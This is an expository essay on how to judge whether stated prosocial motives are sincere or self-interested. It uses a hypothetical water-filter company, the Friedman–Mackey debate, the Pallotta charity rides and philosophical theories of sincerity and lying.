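# Judging Whether Stated Prosocial Motives Are Sincere or a Cover for Self-Interest

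## The problem of a good motive that also pays

People who profit from an activity often say they do it for others. Doctors say they work for their patients, founders say they want to change the world, and most large companies have a mission statement that makes a similar claim. These are value claims, meaning statements that the speaker holds a value or acts on it. Some value claims describe the speaker's real motive, some are a cover for self-interest, and many fall in between. Customers, employers, investors and juries have to judge them, usually as outsiders who at first have little evidence beyond the speaker's word.

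Suppose a company makes household water filters that sell well and at a profit. Its managers say that it exists to bring clean water to everyone. This claim appears on the box and at the top of the annual report, and recruiters repeat it to applicants. Do the managers mean what they say?

### What the words and the sales leave open

Someone who knows only the sentence on the box and the sales figures can't tell whether the company's managers are deeply worried about children who drink dirty water, or care only about money and have noticed that customers like to buy from people who care. Either kind of manager would print the sentence. Either would sell filters, whether to pay for more filters or to get rich, and would improve the product, since a better filter cleans more water and also outsells its rivals. Either might also give filters away after a flood, when television crews are there.

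When an act serves two possible goals at once, observers cannot tell from the act alone which goal the person was pursuing. *Altruism*, an article about research on helping in the psychology magazine In-Mind, compares this to "one equation with two unknowns". Asking the person is not much better, because on a subject as loaded as helping, people often do not know their real goals or will not reveal them.

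Immanuel Kant gives an example of the same difficulty in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). A prudent tradesman charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. His customers are served honestly, but Kant denies that this shows any principle of honesty in the tradesman, since "his own advantage required it", and concludes that he acted from self-interest alone. Kant can specify the motive because he invented the tradesman. A customer in a real shop sees only the fixed price, which an honest tradesman might charge as readily as a calculating one.

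In *Rethinking the Social Responsibility of Business*, a 2005 debate in the magazine *Reason*, the economist Milton Friedman and the chief executives John Mackey and T.J. Rodgers had this argument about Whole Foods, the grocery chain Mackey ran. Mackey described how each store gave 5 percent of its sales to a nonprofit on five days a year. The stores tended to choose nonprofits with large membership lists, whose members came to shop, and each day usually brought in hundreds of new or lapsed customers. Mackey called this "an excellent marketing strategy" but said such programmes would be justified even if they produced no profit or publicity. Friedman replied that they differed mostly in rhetoric. Whole Foods had done well in a competitive industry, he said, and would have gone under or changed hands if it had spent any significant share of its resources on purposes unrelated to the bottom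 line. Mackey answered that Friedman had the order backwards, because Whole Foods made a profit in order to pursue its mission.

The two men agreed on what the stores did but disagreed about why, and nothing in the description of those days could settle that. Mackey said he would approve of the giving even if it earned nothing, but by his own account that situation had not come up. The third debater, T.J. Rodgers of the chip maker Cypress Semiconductor, argued for putting profits first and rejected altruism as a philosophy. He also reported that Cypress had won a Silicon Valley food bank contest for the most food donated per employee 13 years in a row, giving a million pounds of food in 2004. He counted morale, recruitment and good publicity among the returns. His company's generosity was much the same as that of Mackey's, though Mackey professed to care for the community and Rodgers for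 shareholders.

Stating a good motive can be profitable too. Mackey told Friedman that even if their positions amounted to the same thing, his own wording had the superior "marketing power". He was probably right, and that gives a company interested only in profit a reason to adopt the same wording.

### Four possibilities

A prosocial motive aims at the good of other people, and a self-interested motive aims at the agent's own money, status, power or comfort. "Aim" here means what the person wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else or as a welcome side effect. The filter company's managers might want people to have clean water and earn money to make that possible, or they might supply clean water in order to make money. The filters they supply and the money they earn look the same in both cases.

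Profit therefore does not disprove a claim to be acting on a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* points out that an act can be altruistic without requiring a sacrifice, as when a man too ill to use his theatre ticket rings the box office so that somebody else can have the seat. A person can also have more than one motive for an act. A driver who slows down near a playground may care about the children and also fear a conviction for reckless driving. Prosocial and self-interested motives that contribute to the same act, as these do, are called mixed motives.

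So there are at least four things that could be true of the filter company.

1. The value governs conduct. The managers want people to have clean water, and they treat profit as a way of getting it to them.
2. The value and profit both govern. The managers want people to have clean water and also want to be rich, and either wish can tip a decision.
3. The managers believe their claim, but profit governs. Each of them would say in private that clean water comes first, and their decisions follow the money. This takes some self-deception, meaning that they keep a belief against strong evidence because they want it to be true.
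4. The managers know that the claim is false. They want profit, and they use the sentence because it sells filters.

All four lead to the same conduct as long as providing clean water is also profitable. They lead to different conduct in a conflict case, where serving the stated value and serving self-interest require different acts. Suppose that a city where the company sells half its filters is considering a treatment plant, which would make the tap water safe for every resident and end filter sales there. The company holds years of test results on the city's water, and the city's engineers need those results to get the plant financed.

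| What is true of the managers | What they do with the test results | How they talk about it among themselves |
|---|---|---|
| The value governs | Hand them over | They work out how to survive the loss |
| Value and profit both govern | Hand them over if the loss is bearable, stall or bargain if it is not | They argue openly about how much they can afford |
| They believe the claim, but profit governs | Keep them back | They persuade one another that the plant would be bad for clean water, since pipes leak and cities neglect maintenance |
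| They know the claim is false | Keep them back, unless the good publicity is worth more than the sales | They discuss sales |

People use this kind of reasoning all the time. To find out whether a student likes the subject or only wants the grade, In-Mind suggests looking at whether the interest lasts after the grades are in. If it does, the grade was not the ultimate goal. Psychologists have used the same reasoning in experiments. They led some participants to feel strong concern for a person in need and others to feel little, then varied how easily the participants could walk away from the suffering. Someone who helps only to end their own discomfort should help less when leaving is easy, because leaving then ends the discomfort with less trouble. Participants who felt little concern did help less when leaving was easy, but those who felt strong concern still helped at a high rate. In-Mind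 concludes from these and related experiments, more than 30 in all, that altruism is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more careful and describes the controversy as continuing. The filter case needs only the experiments' method, which is to remove the selfish payoff and see whether the conduct continues.

A conflict case is still harder to judge than the table suggests, most obviously because the third and fourth rows lead to nearly the same act. Withholding the test results shows that the managers put profit first, but not whether they were fooling themselves or only the public. Determining which requires evidence of what they believed, such as internal messages.

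Managers who really put clean water first might also withhold the results. If sales in this city pay for filters in ten poorer towns, losing the city means dirtier water elsewhere. Mackey made this kind of argument when he said that Whole Foods could not improve the world's nutrition unless it was highly profitable. The argument is sometimes correct, but anyone can make it, whatever their motive, and a judge can only check it by asking where the money goes. A case where the extra profit would go straight to the owners is a much better test than one where it would pay for more filters.

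Some people care about others but will never accept a loss for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who does nothing unless it is best for himself, but who is often glad, and partly motivated, when his choice also benefits others. His acts are altruistic in what the entry calls the weak sense, but never in the strong sense, which requires acting despite a perceived loss to oneself. A company run by such people would fail every conflict case, but it would be wrong to infer that its managers felt nothing. If two cartridges cost the same and sold equally well, they would choose the one that removes more lead. On one common definition, that is enough to hold a value. *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, a psychology article, defines a value as a relative preference, so a person values one state over another if they would consistently choose it, all other things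 being equal. But the managers said that the company exists to provide clean water. That is a claim about what comes first, and a choice between equally profitable cartridges cannot support it.

Talk of "the managers" also hides the fact that a company has no single mind, so the people in it may have different motives. In *A Friedman doctrine*, the newspaper essay that the *Reason* debate looked back to, Friedman (1970) objected to loose talk about the responsibilities of "business", arguing that only people can have responsibilities. The same caution applies to motives. The founder of the filter company may be devoted to clean water while the head of sales thinks the slogan is a joke, and the investors may never have read it. "The company's motive" is best taken as shorthand for whatever moves the people who make the decision in question, within the limits that owners and competitors set.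 Different people may decide the price of a cartridge and what happens to the test results, so the motives behind those decisions may differ.

### Motive and justification

Whether the managers mean what they say is a separate question from whether they ought to be selling filters. The first is about their motive, which is what moved them to act. The second is about justification, which is what would make the act right, whether or not anybody had it in mind. Philosophers call the reasons for which a person acts "motivating reasons" and the reasons that count in favour of the act "normative reasons".

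Someone can have a bad motive for doing something worthwhile, or a good motive for doing something that isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a Chancellor, or finance minister, who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband's company makes low-sugar drinks, but her bad motive doesn't weaken the case for it. The 2009 version of *Reasons for Action* has Lancelot campaigning for the rainforest only to impress Guinevere, though the rainforest may still be well worth saving.

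Good motives likewise don't justify an action. Suppose the filter managers care deeply about clean water but have misread their own laboratory results, and the filter lets arsenic through. They should stop selling it, even though their concern is real. Proof that the managers are greedy or sincere is not evidence of whether the filter works. People arguing about companies easily confuse the managers' motives with the quality of the product, partly because attacking someone's motives takes less work than testing the product.

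### Credulity and cynicism

Someone judging another person's stated values can be too credulous and believe in a commitment that doesn't guide that person's conduct, or too cynical and dismiss one that does.

People who trust an insincere claim lose by it. Customers pay extra for a mission that exists only on the packaging. Engineers accept lower salaries to work for a cause, and the difference goes to the owners. The city, believing that the company cares about clean water, lets it test its own filters instead of using an independent laboratory. Honest competitors lose as well, since a firm that spends money on its values is at a disadvantage against one that gets the same credit just for claiming to have them. Friedman thought that companies often used the language of social responsibility as a "cloak" for spending that self-interest already justified. He could not "summon much indignation"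 about it, given that public attitudes rewarded the practice, but he admired the owners who refused to join in because they thought it close to fraud.

The harm done by cynicism is harder to see, because it is mostly things that don't happen. The city turns down test results that the managers offered in good faith, and the plant opens two years late. A good engineer goes to work somewhere else. If nobody ever believes managers who say they are acting on their values, those who make sacrifices for their values get no more trust than those who make none, and they have one less reason to keep making them.

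Cynicism can also take a form that no evidence could refute. The seventeenth-century moralist La Rochefoucauld, whom In-Mind quotes, held that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain in which self-love hopes to gain. Someone determined to believe this can explain away any sacrifice. They can say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade wanted to escape guilt, hoped for glory, or misjudged the danger. If the filter company gives up half its sales to help the city, they can say it wanted the publicity. Any of these explanations might be true in a particular case, but someone who would have concluded "self-interest" whatever the managers did has learned nothing about their motives from what they did.

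How much harm each mistake does depends on the decision. A household choosing between two filters with the same independent test results loses almost nothing by misjudging the managers' motives. A city about to sign a twenty-year contract that leaves water testing to the company could lose a great deal by wrongly trusting the managers, but it can protect itself fairly cheaply by hiring its own laboratory. Suspicion is the more harmful mistake if the company has offered its test results for free and the engineers can check them in a week.

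## Deciding whether the motive matters

Anyone trying to work out what the filter company's managers really want should first ask what they would do differently if they knew. A parent buying a filter needs to know whether it removes lead, how long a cartridge lasts and what it costs. The city's engineers need to know whether a treatment plant would cost less than a filter in every kitchen. Tests and prices settle questions like these, whatever the managers' motives.

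### From "they profit" to "it is false"

A common shortcut treats the profit itself as a refutation. Spelled out for the sentence on the filter box, it goes like this:

1. The managers make money when customers believe that the company exists to bring clean water to everyone.
2. So they say it because it makes money.
3. Whatever people say because it makes them money is false.
4. So the company does not exist to bring clean water to everyone.

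Making money from a prosocial statement doesn't show that a company's managers are insincere, because managers who mean it make money from it too. Mackey told Friedman openly that his wording had marketing power, but someone can advertise a value because it sells and still hold it. Even if the managers were insincere, the claim on the box could be true. A surgeon earns a fee by telling a patient that a broken leg needs setting, and the leg may well be broken.

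Logicians call this kind of argument a circumstantial ad hominem. The philosopher David Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, says it alleges "some self-interested motive or dogmatic bias" behind an opponent's position. He reports that textbooks typically class it as a fallacy, on the ground that the motive is irrelevant to the merits of the position. Palomar College's teaching page *Ad Hominem* gives the example of a person who won't be persuaded by a munitions factory worker that a bigger military budget is desirable. The worker's argument may be weak, but the only way to find out is to examine the argument itself.

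Value claims don't quite fit the textbook rule. The managers' motive has no bearing on whether the filter removes lead, but "we exist to bring clean water to everyone" is a claim about their motive, so evidence that they put money first would count directly against it. The fact that the claim makes them money is not such evidence on its own, because it would make them money whatever they put first.

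A weaker argument from the same starting point does work. Suppose nobody can check the claim, so the managers' word is the only reason to believe it. Their word is a good reason only if they would be unlikely to make the claim if it were false. But they profit from making it whether or not it is true, so they might well make it anyway. A listener should therefore be about as unsure after hearing the claim as before, but shouldn't conclude that it is false. *The Rejection of Testimony*, an essay on when such arguments are legitimate, similarly holds that irrelevant facts about a speaker cannot show that an argument's conclusion is false, but that doubts about the speaker's impartiality or sincerity can be a reason to think it may not be true.

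A speaker's self-interest is a reason to discount only the claims that we have to take on the speaker's word. If a company publishes its laboratory results and an independent laboratory reproduces them, the managers' interest in the outcome no longer matters. It matters a good deal when the company publishes a summary of tests that it chose and ran itself, because the managers could have left out the failures. Courts follow similar reasoning when they require a judge with a personal stake in a case to step aside. A judge who owned shares in the defendant might still rule correctly, but nobody could check whether the shares had influenced the ruling.

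Keeping to the weaker argument is hard. In *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, Yap argues that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A city councillor might agree that the managers' greed has no bearing on an independent test and still trust the test less.

### What knowing the motive is good for

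There are three purposes for which the filter managers' motive does matter.

One decision for which motive matters is whether to trust claims that nobody has verified. The company tells customers to replace the cartridge every three months. It earns twice as much from that advice as it would from telling them to wait six, and a household cannot see when a cartridge has stopped working. Managers who put clean water first would recommend whatever interval their tests supported, but managers who put profit first might recommend three months even if their tests showed that the cartridge lasted six. A customer who follows the advice is relying on the managers' motives, or at least on their fear of being found out, until somebody else measures how long cartridges last and the customer can rely on that measurement instead.

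Another is predicting what the company will do when its incentives change. While it has rivals, greedy managers and devoted ones both improve the product. If the company buys its last competitor, managers who care mainly about profit will be tempted to raise the price and stop paying for research, while those who care mainly about clean water have a reason to keep the filter good and affordable. A city signing a twenty-year contract needs to know which kind it is dealing with, and can judge partly by what the managers have given up for clean water in the past. The city can rely less on their motives by writing the price and the lead limit into the contract, with penalties. It should probably do so even if it trusts them completely, because they may retire or sell the company, and the next managers may want something else.

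Motive also matters for assigning credit and blame. Suppose two companies each give a thousand filters to a flooded town, one because its managers are worried about the families and the other because television crews have arrived. The families get the same water either way, but a mayor who wants to thank someone for their kindness has a reason to treat the companies differently. Managers who let arsenic through because they misread their laboratory results have made a terrible mistake, but it is much worse to read the results correctly and keep selling.

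### Kant's merchant and Smith's

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (quoted earlier under an older English title), Kant uses the example of a tradesman who charges everyone the same price to explain when an act earns moral credit. He holds that an act has moral worth only if it is done because it is a duty, not if it merely conforms to duty. The tradesman's fixed price conforms to duty but earns him no moral credit, because he was looking after his own advantage. The philosopher J. David Velleman contrasts him with a shopkeeper whose honesty has moral worth because he would like to shortchange his customers and refrains solely because it is forbidden.

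Kant's standard for moral worth is stricter than the test of whether a value claim is sincere. He describes people who help others because they enjoy spreading happiness, with no thought of vanity or gain, and says that their acts deserve "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". Their help would have moral worth only if they were numbed by grief, felt nothing for anyone, and helped anyway out of duty. By this standard, filter managers who are moved by the thought of children drinking clean water would earn no moral credit for acting on that feeling, even though their claim to be acting for others would be sincere.

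Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in a chapter reprinted as *On Free Trade*, that people who invest for their own gain look for the use of their money that produces the most value. Because a society's annual revenue is the total value of what it produces, each of them raises that revenue without meaning to, "led by an invisible hand". Smith thought they frequently served society better this way than when they really intended to. He added that he had never known much good come from people who "affected to trade for the publick good", where "affected" means roughly "made a show of". He offered this as an observation, without examples. The doubt applies to sincere people too, since an investor can want to benefit the public without knowing how.

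Kant and Smith agree that a self-interested trader can serve people well. But Kant also wants to know whether the trader deserves moral credit, which only the motive can settle. Smith, in this passage, is concerned with what benefits the public, and he thinks professed public spirit is a poor guide to that. A customer choosing between two shops can follow Smith and ignore the shopkeepers' motives.

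Neither Kant nor Smith shows that self-interest will always serve the customer. Kant's prudent merchant keeps to his fixed price "where there is much commercial traffic", which suggests that he might behave differently in a village with only one shop. Kant also observes that someone who tells the truth only out of prudence can sometimes gain a great deal by abandoning the habit. Smith complains in the same chapter about merchants and manufacturers who obtained restrictions on imports and so kept the home market to themselves. AdamSmithWorks' *Guidebook to the Wealth of Nations* explains that these men said restricting trade was good for the country when it was good for them. The filter company's customers need not worry much about its greed if it is competing to remove more lead, but they should if it is lobbying the city to drop the treatment plant.

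### The charity rides

Dan Pallotta, an American fundraiser, did not pretend to be selfless. He told a reporter that he was not "Gandhi or Mother Teresa", according to the HIV magazine POZ. His for-profit company, Pallotta TeamWorks, ran long-distance bicycle rides for AIDS charities from 1994 and three-day walks for breast cancer from 1998. He was paid $394,500 in 2001. *Madison Avenue Mercies*, by the journalists Kristof and WuDunn, reports that his events had raised $582 million by 2002 and delivered $82 million after expenses that year.

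Many of Dan Pallotta's critics attacked his motives. One denounced his "greed and unabashed profiteering". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Maverick's Defense* (2008) reports that the president of the Avon Foundation, his partner in the breast cancer walks, later cited his stated goal to "get rich doing good" as a sign that his company, Pallotta TeamWorks, had priorities other than the cause. Other critics objected to the costs, which took about half of each dollar donated. In 2002 the company held more AIDS rides than the public would support, and the share going to charity fell to 17 percent. Avon announced that it would run its own walks, and Pallotta TeamWorks collapsed.

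The charities then received much less. Kristof and WuDunn report that the net amount raised for breast cancer fell from nearly $77 million in 2002 to $11 million under Avon in 2003, while the number of walkers fell from more than 48,000 to 8,000. The California AIDS rides brought their charities $6 million in 2001 and $1.6 million in 2002, after the charities broke with Pallotta. Kristof and WuDunn, who are sympathetic to him, attribute the declines to the new organisers' cuts in promotion.

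The AIDS figures are weaker evidence for that than they look. The Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Ride Founder Lays Off L.A. Staff* (2002) reports that two California rides competed that year. The charities' own ride raised $4.4 million before costs, beating Pallotta's, which raised $2.7 million a month later with slightly more riders. A single ride had raised $11 million the year before, so some of the fall must have come from splitting the riders and quarrelling in public. The breast cancer figures are more striking, but they cover Avon's first year alone. Its walks continued for 15 years and raised $646 million in total, according to the Peer-to-Peer Professional Forum's *After 15 Years and $646 Million, Avon Sunsets Walk Series*.

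A donor who wanted to pay for cancer research needed to know how much money each possible organiser would deliver after costs. Pallotta's salary was one of those costs, equal to about half a percent of what his events delivered in 2002, but his wish to be rich was irrelevant. The complaint about overheads was fair because it concerned how much reached the charities, and it would have been just as fair if he had worked for nothing, since an unpaid organiser can still waste half the money.

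His motive did matter where donors could not see what was happening or where his interests diverged from theirs. POZ listed the company's closed books among the complaints, and reported that the company charged a production fee of $120,000 to $180,000 per city on top of costs. Such a fee gives an organiser a reason to put on another ride even if little will be left for the charity. Donors could have dealt with both problems by insisting on open accounts and a fee tied to what the charities received.

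### Praise for anonymous donors

According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Pallotta's story prompted the psychologist George Newman to study how people judge charity that also makes a profit. *Maimonides' Ladder*, a study by De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues, also opens with the story. It asks why people care so much about a donor's anonymity, recognition or private benefit when none of these changes how much the gift helps.

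The title refers to the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who ranked eight ways of giving. The highest is a gift that frees the recipient from needing charity, such as a loan to start a business. The second is a gift where neither side knows who the other is, and gifts made in person rank lower. In the first experiment, 358 people read about four men who each gave $50 to a family of hurricane victims, and rated each man from 0 to 100.

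| How the donor gave | How charitable he is | How likely he is to give again |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side learned who the other was | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| The donor saw a photo of the family | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| Donor and family exchanged photos | 73.9 | 71.6 |
| The family saw a photo of the donor | 67.7 | 66.9 |

The family received $50 every time. In a later experiment, participants compared an anonymous $10,000 gift with a larger gift from a donor who enclosed his photo and business card. Even when he gave $1 million, only 47 percent called him the more charitable donor.

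When people imagined being flood victims and chose between $10,000 from an anonymous donor and $20,000 from one who sent his photo, 85 percent took the $20,000. Among people who judged the donors as outsiders, only 48 percent thought the one who gave more was the more charitable. If outsiders' disapproval discourages such donors, victims will receive less money.

Anonymity can benefit recipients in a way that the amount given doesn't reflect. Maimonides recommended it partly because it spares them embarrassment, which is part of their welfare.

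De Freitas and colleagues also offer an explanation that makes the outsiders' judgment reasonable. People need to choose whom to cooperate with, and someone who gives when there is nothing to gain will probably do so again. The last column of the table fits this explanation, since participants expected the anonymous donor to be the most likely to give again. But participants were guessing about invented donors, and the experiments did not track whether real donors gave again. The researchers themselves say that donors who expect praise may be more likely to give, both now and in the future.

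Which donor is the better prospect therefore depends on whether the praise will continue. De Freitas and colleagues mention two philanthropists who took back a $3 million gift to a zoo because the plaque with their names was too small. A zoo needs to know why donors are giving if it is about to start building because of a pledge, but it can ignore their motives once it has received and spent the money.

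## Deciding what would make the claim sincere

Every year for ten years, the chief executive of the filter company has told new engineers that clean water matters more than sales. She agrees with this whenever she thinks about it, and she tells her family the same. Over the same period, she has dropped a cheap filter for village wells, fought a stricter limit on lead and withheld the test results from the city. Each time, she acted to protect sales and found another reason to give. Is she sincere when she talks to the engineers?

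Speakers are sincere when the state of mind they present matches the one they are in. Philosophers disagree about exactly what has to match, so the chief executive is sincere on some accounts and insincere on others.

### Believing what one says

On the simplest account, an assertion is insincere if and only if the speaker does not believe it. In *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, Chan and Kahane (2011) report that this was the dominant view until recently and argue that it has persuasive counterexamples. The usual counterexamples involve people who are wrong about their own minds.

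Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, describes a man who has a repressed belief that he is a coward but thinks he doesn't believe it. If he tells people he is a coward, for some purpose of his own, he says what he believes but is still insincere. Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, gives similar cases about tastes. Michael says he likes cherries because he thinks he does, but he doesn't. Sara thinks she dislikes vanilla ice cream, but she actually likes it. She wants to sabotage an ice cream factory that admits only enthusiasts, so she tells the guards that vanilla is delicious. If sincerity required people to have the taste they express, Michael would be insincere and Sara sincere, which seems backwards.

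Some philosophers would resist these cases. Marcus, in *To Believe is to Know that You Believe*, argues that nobody can believe something without knowing that they do. That would rule out the coward's repressed belief, but not the cases of Michael and Sara, who are mistaken about what they like. Eriksson mentions another reply, which is to accept that Michael is insincere by accident and that Sara, though disingenuous, has told the guards the truth about herself.

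Chan and Kahane list four conditions that philosophers have proposed instead, and argue that each also has counterexamples. The table applies the simple account and these four alternatives to the chief executive's sentence.

| An assertion is insincere if the speaker | Verdict on the chief executive |
|---|---|
| does not believe it | Depends on whether belief shows in words or in deeds |
| does not express her belief in it | Depends on the same thing, since she cannot express a belief of her own that she lacks |
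| does not believe that she believes it | Sincere, because she thinks she believes it |
| does not assent to it | Sincere, because she agrees with it whenever she considers it |
| does not express any of these states | Sincere, because expressing one of them is enough |

The first two verdicts are open because philosophers disagree about what belief is. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, describes the view that belief is tied mainly to speech and conscious judgement, so that people whose behaviour conflicts with their words still believe what they say. On this view, the chief executive believes her sentence. Marley-Payne rejects the view, and so does the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. *Substantial Self-Knowledge and the Necessity of Avowal* quotes him as suggesting that our beliefs and values are what our "overall patterns of action and reaction" reflect. If he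 is right, ten years of choosing sales is strong evidence that she doesn't believe her sentence.

A person who assents to a claim usually also believes that she believes it, but she can do one without the other. Suppose that, after a colleague goes through her record with her, the chief executive reluctantly concludes that she can't really believe that clean water matters more than sales. The next time she considers the claim that it does, it may still strike her as obviously true. She would then assent to the claim without believing that she believes it.

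Andreas Stokke, a philosopher of language, thinks a speaker's sincerity depends on her conscious attitudes. According to a review of his book *Lying and Insincerity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that someone is insincere if she says something she consciously believes to be false, even if her unconscious beliefs support it. On this view, insincerity depends on attitudes that speakers can be held responsible for. The chief executive has no conscious doubts, so she would not count as insincere.

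In *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, Unnsteinsson (2023) argues that a speaker's words sometimes express an unconscious attitude rather than a conscious one. He imagines telling his assistant, who has to buy a friend's birthday present, that a golden bathtub would be nice. In the example, he firmly believes that the friend should have one but is ashamed to admit it even to himself, so he thinks of the remark as only a suggestion. An assistant who buys a gold chaise longue instead has misunderstood him, which suggests that his words expressed the hidden belief.

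The argument depends on a sentence that fits both attitudes, and Unnsteinsson says it would not work for a speaker whose hidden belief contradicts the words. It therefore doesn't show that the chief executive is insincere when she says that clean water matters more than sales. Vaguer value claims are easier to make sincerely. The argument might apply if she said only that clean water is "important to us", which could express either a top priority or a mild preference. If she has only a mild preference, her words may express just that, and she would be sincere in a sense that neither she nor the engineers had in mind.

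### Openness, self-presentation and good communication

Eriksson thinks people disagree about cases like Michael's because the word "sincerity" covers several conceptions that suit different purposes. One conception, that sincere words show a state of mind the speaker really has, is useful in the theory of language, and he sets out three others.

One is spontaneity. The philosopher Bernard Williams described sincerity at its most basic as "simply openness, a lack of inhibition". People say what they think unless they have a reason to adjust it, so on this view insincerity takes effort. The sentence on the filter box is unlikely to be sincere in this sense if copywriters and lawyers spent weeks on it. A remark that a manager makes when he thinks the microphone is off is more likely to be. But Michael's answer would be no less sincere if he had thought carefully about whether he likes cherries.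 Spontaneous remarks can also misrepresent the speaker's mind. A self-deceived man may say at once that his girlfriend is not having an affair, although at some level he knows that she is.

Moran objects to Williams's claim that insincere assertions always aim to misinform. He imagines a student in an exam who repeats his lecturer's account of the causes of the American Civil War, which plays down slavery, although the student isn't convinced by it. Moran says that the student speaks insincerely but isn't trying to mislead anyone. Eriksson replies that the question of sincerity hardly arises, because people in an exam aren't telling each other what they believe. The same could be said of a call-centre worker who reads the company's mission statement from a card. Ridge (2006), in *Sincerity and Expressivism*, separates insincerity from mere non-sincerity, and the call-centre worker seems closer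 to non-sincere than insincere.

Moran also doubts that sincere speech gets its value from openness. A sincere statement is only as reliable as the speaker's self-knowledge, and a person's face or conduct is often a better guide to what they feel. He argues that sincere telling matters because the speaker takes responsibility for the claim and accepts the burden of explaining and justifying it. So if one of the new engineers asked the chief executive what clean water has ever cost the company, she would owe him an answer.

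Putriningrum replies in *The Importance of Sincerity* that people who speak spontaneously may not have considered what they are committing themselves to. Their sincerity therefore guarantees neither that they believe their words nor that they are committed to them. The engineer may be entitled to an answer, but he can't tell from the chief executive's sincerity whether she will stand by what she said when that becomes expensive.

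On the next conception, sincere speakers present themselves as they take themselves to be. Ridge holds that a speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker believes that she has whatever state of mind she believes it to express. A sincere speaker can therefore be wrong about her own state of mind, as Michael is about his tastes, or about what her words express. Eriksson illustrates the second mistake with Elvis, who thinks that "sorry" expresses shame when it expresses regret. Elvis feels ashamed of having offended Priscilla but feels no regret, and says "sorry". On Ridge's account he is sincere. So is a manager who says "we care about our customers" and supposes that in business the phrase means only that the company answers complaints promptly. Customers who take the phrase to express something warmer have misunderstood him, but he hasn't tried to fool them.

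Eriksson develops a third conception, sincerity as a communicative virtue, which asks more of the speaker. She must meet four conditions:

1. She believes that she has the state of mind she takes her words to express.
2. She wants her listeners to believe this because of what she says.
3. She does not want her words to make them think she has some other state of mind, one that she believes she lacks.
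4. She has adequate justification for expressing the state of mind she takes her words to express.

The condition about misleading listeners covers people who deceive by telling the truth. Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors came up and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away", he replied, and rowed on. He believed what he said, but he must have known they would infer that he wasn't Athanasius. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief and Assertion* gives another example, in which a speaker truthfully reports that a blue Lincoln was parked outside Mrs Jones's house last night, so that the listener will suspect her husband of an affair. The filter company could do the same by announcing that it gave a thousand filters to flood victims, if the filters were old stock it would otherwise have had to pay to scrap and the managers wanted the public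 to believe they felt a concern they knew they didn't feel.

The requirement of justification comes from the case of David, a sex addict who has repeatedly promised his wife that he would stop being unfaithful and has broken every promise almost at once. Each time, he believes he intends to keep his word. Eriksson doubts that the latest promise is sincere in the sense that matters here, because David should know by now that he will break it. If he had just returned from treatment, he would have better grounds for promising.

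The chief executive resembles David before the treatment. She believes that clean water comes first for her, but she made all the decisions that suggest otherwise and could have looked them up. She passes the first three conditions and probably fails the fourth. Eriksson doesn't say how much justification a speaker needs, but suggests it may depend on the circumstances and on the relation between speaker and listener. A founder in her first month has no record to check, so it would be harsh to hold her to the same standard. Eriksson recommends this conception for praise and blame, and it explains why someone might criticise the chief executive without calling her a liar.

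The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that a statement can be insincere because it faithfully expresses an insincere thought. *Sincerity in Thought* (2022), an essay on her view, imagines a babysitter who leaves her Rottweiler with the baby while she goes out for cigarettes. Asked why, she says she assumed the dog would stay still. She may not be lying, since that may be what she told herself, but the thought may have been insincere when she had it. If so, not knowing that it was false doesn't excuse her, and she is to blame for not knowing. When the chief executive says she assumed that the city's engineers had other data, the question is whether she ever honestly examined that assumption.

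### What "we care" expresses

So far the chief executive has made a statement about what matters. Companies more often say "we care about clean water", which is harder to judge.

Speech acts differ in the state of mind they express. In a list that Eriksson takes from the philosopher John Searle, an assertion expresses a belief, a request expresses a desire, a promise expresses an intention and thanks express gratitude. Unnsteinsson's *Authentic Speech and Insincerity* (2023) explains the difference between beliefs and intentions with the word "milk", written either on an inventory of the fridge or on a shopping list. If there is no milk in the fridge, the inventory is wrong, but the shopping list just hasn't been acted on yet.

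"We care about clean water" reports a fact about the managers and also expresses a desire for people to have clean water, usually with some intention to act on it. To say "this filter removes lead" sincerely, a speaker only has to believe it. The chief executive believes that she cares, so her sentence is sincere as a report. But if caring involves being moved to act, she lacks the desire that the sentence also expresses. She would therefore be insincere on an account that requires speakers to have every state they express, though she is sincere on Ridge's account because she believes that she has the desire.

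The desire may also be of the wrong kind. A sales manager who wants people to drink clean water only because they will need his filters can truthfully say "we want everyone to have clean water". If he knows customers will think he wants this for its own sake, and hopes they will, he is misleading them with a true statement, as Athanasius did.

Philosophers disagree about whether statements about what matters, such as the chief executive's sentence to the engineers, express desires at all. Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes such as approval, much as ordinary assertions express beliefs. *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox* argues against them by testing this parallel. It is absurd to say "it is raining, but I don't believe it", but much less absurd to say "clean water matters more than sales, but I can't bring myself to care", which sounds like a confession. If the objection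 is right, the chief executive could sincerely tell the engineers that clean water matters more than sales without caring about it at all. She couldn't defend "we care about clean water" in the same way, because she would be stating outright that the managers care.

### Lying and bullshit

On a traditional definition that goes back to Augustine, people lie when they say something they believe is false and intend the listener to believe it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stokke does not require the statement to actually be false. In his example, a politician named Tony tells the public that there are weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, although intelligence reports have convinced him that there are none. The weapons turn out to exist, but Tony has still lied. By the same reasoning, a marketing director who privately thinks the managers care only about money is lying when he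 writes that they care about clean water, even if they do.

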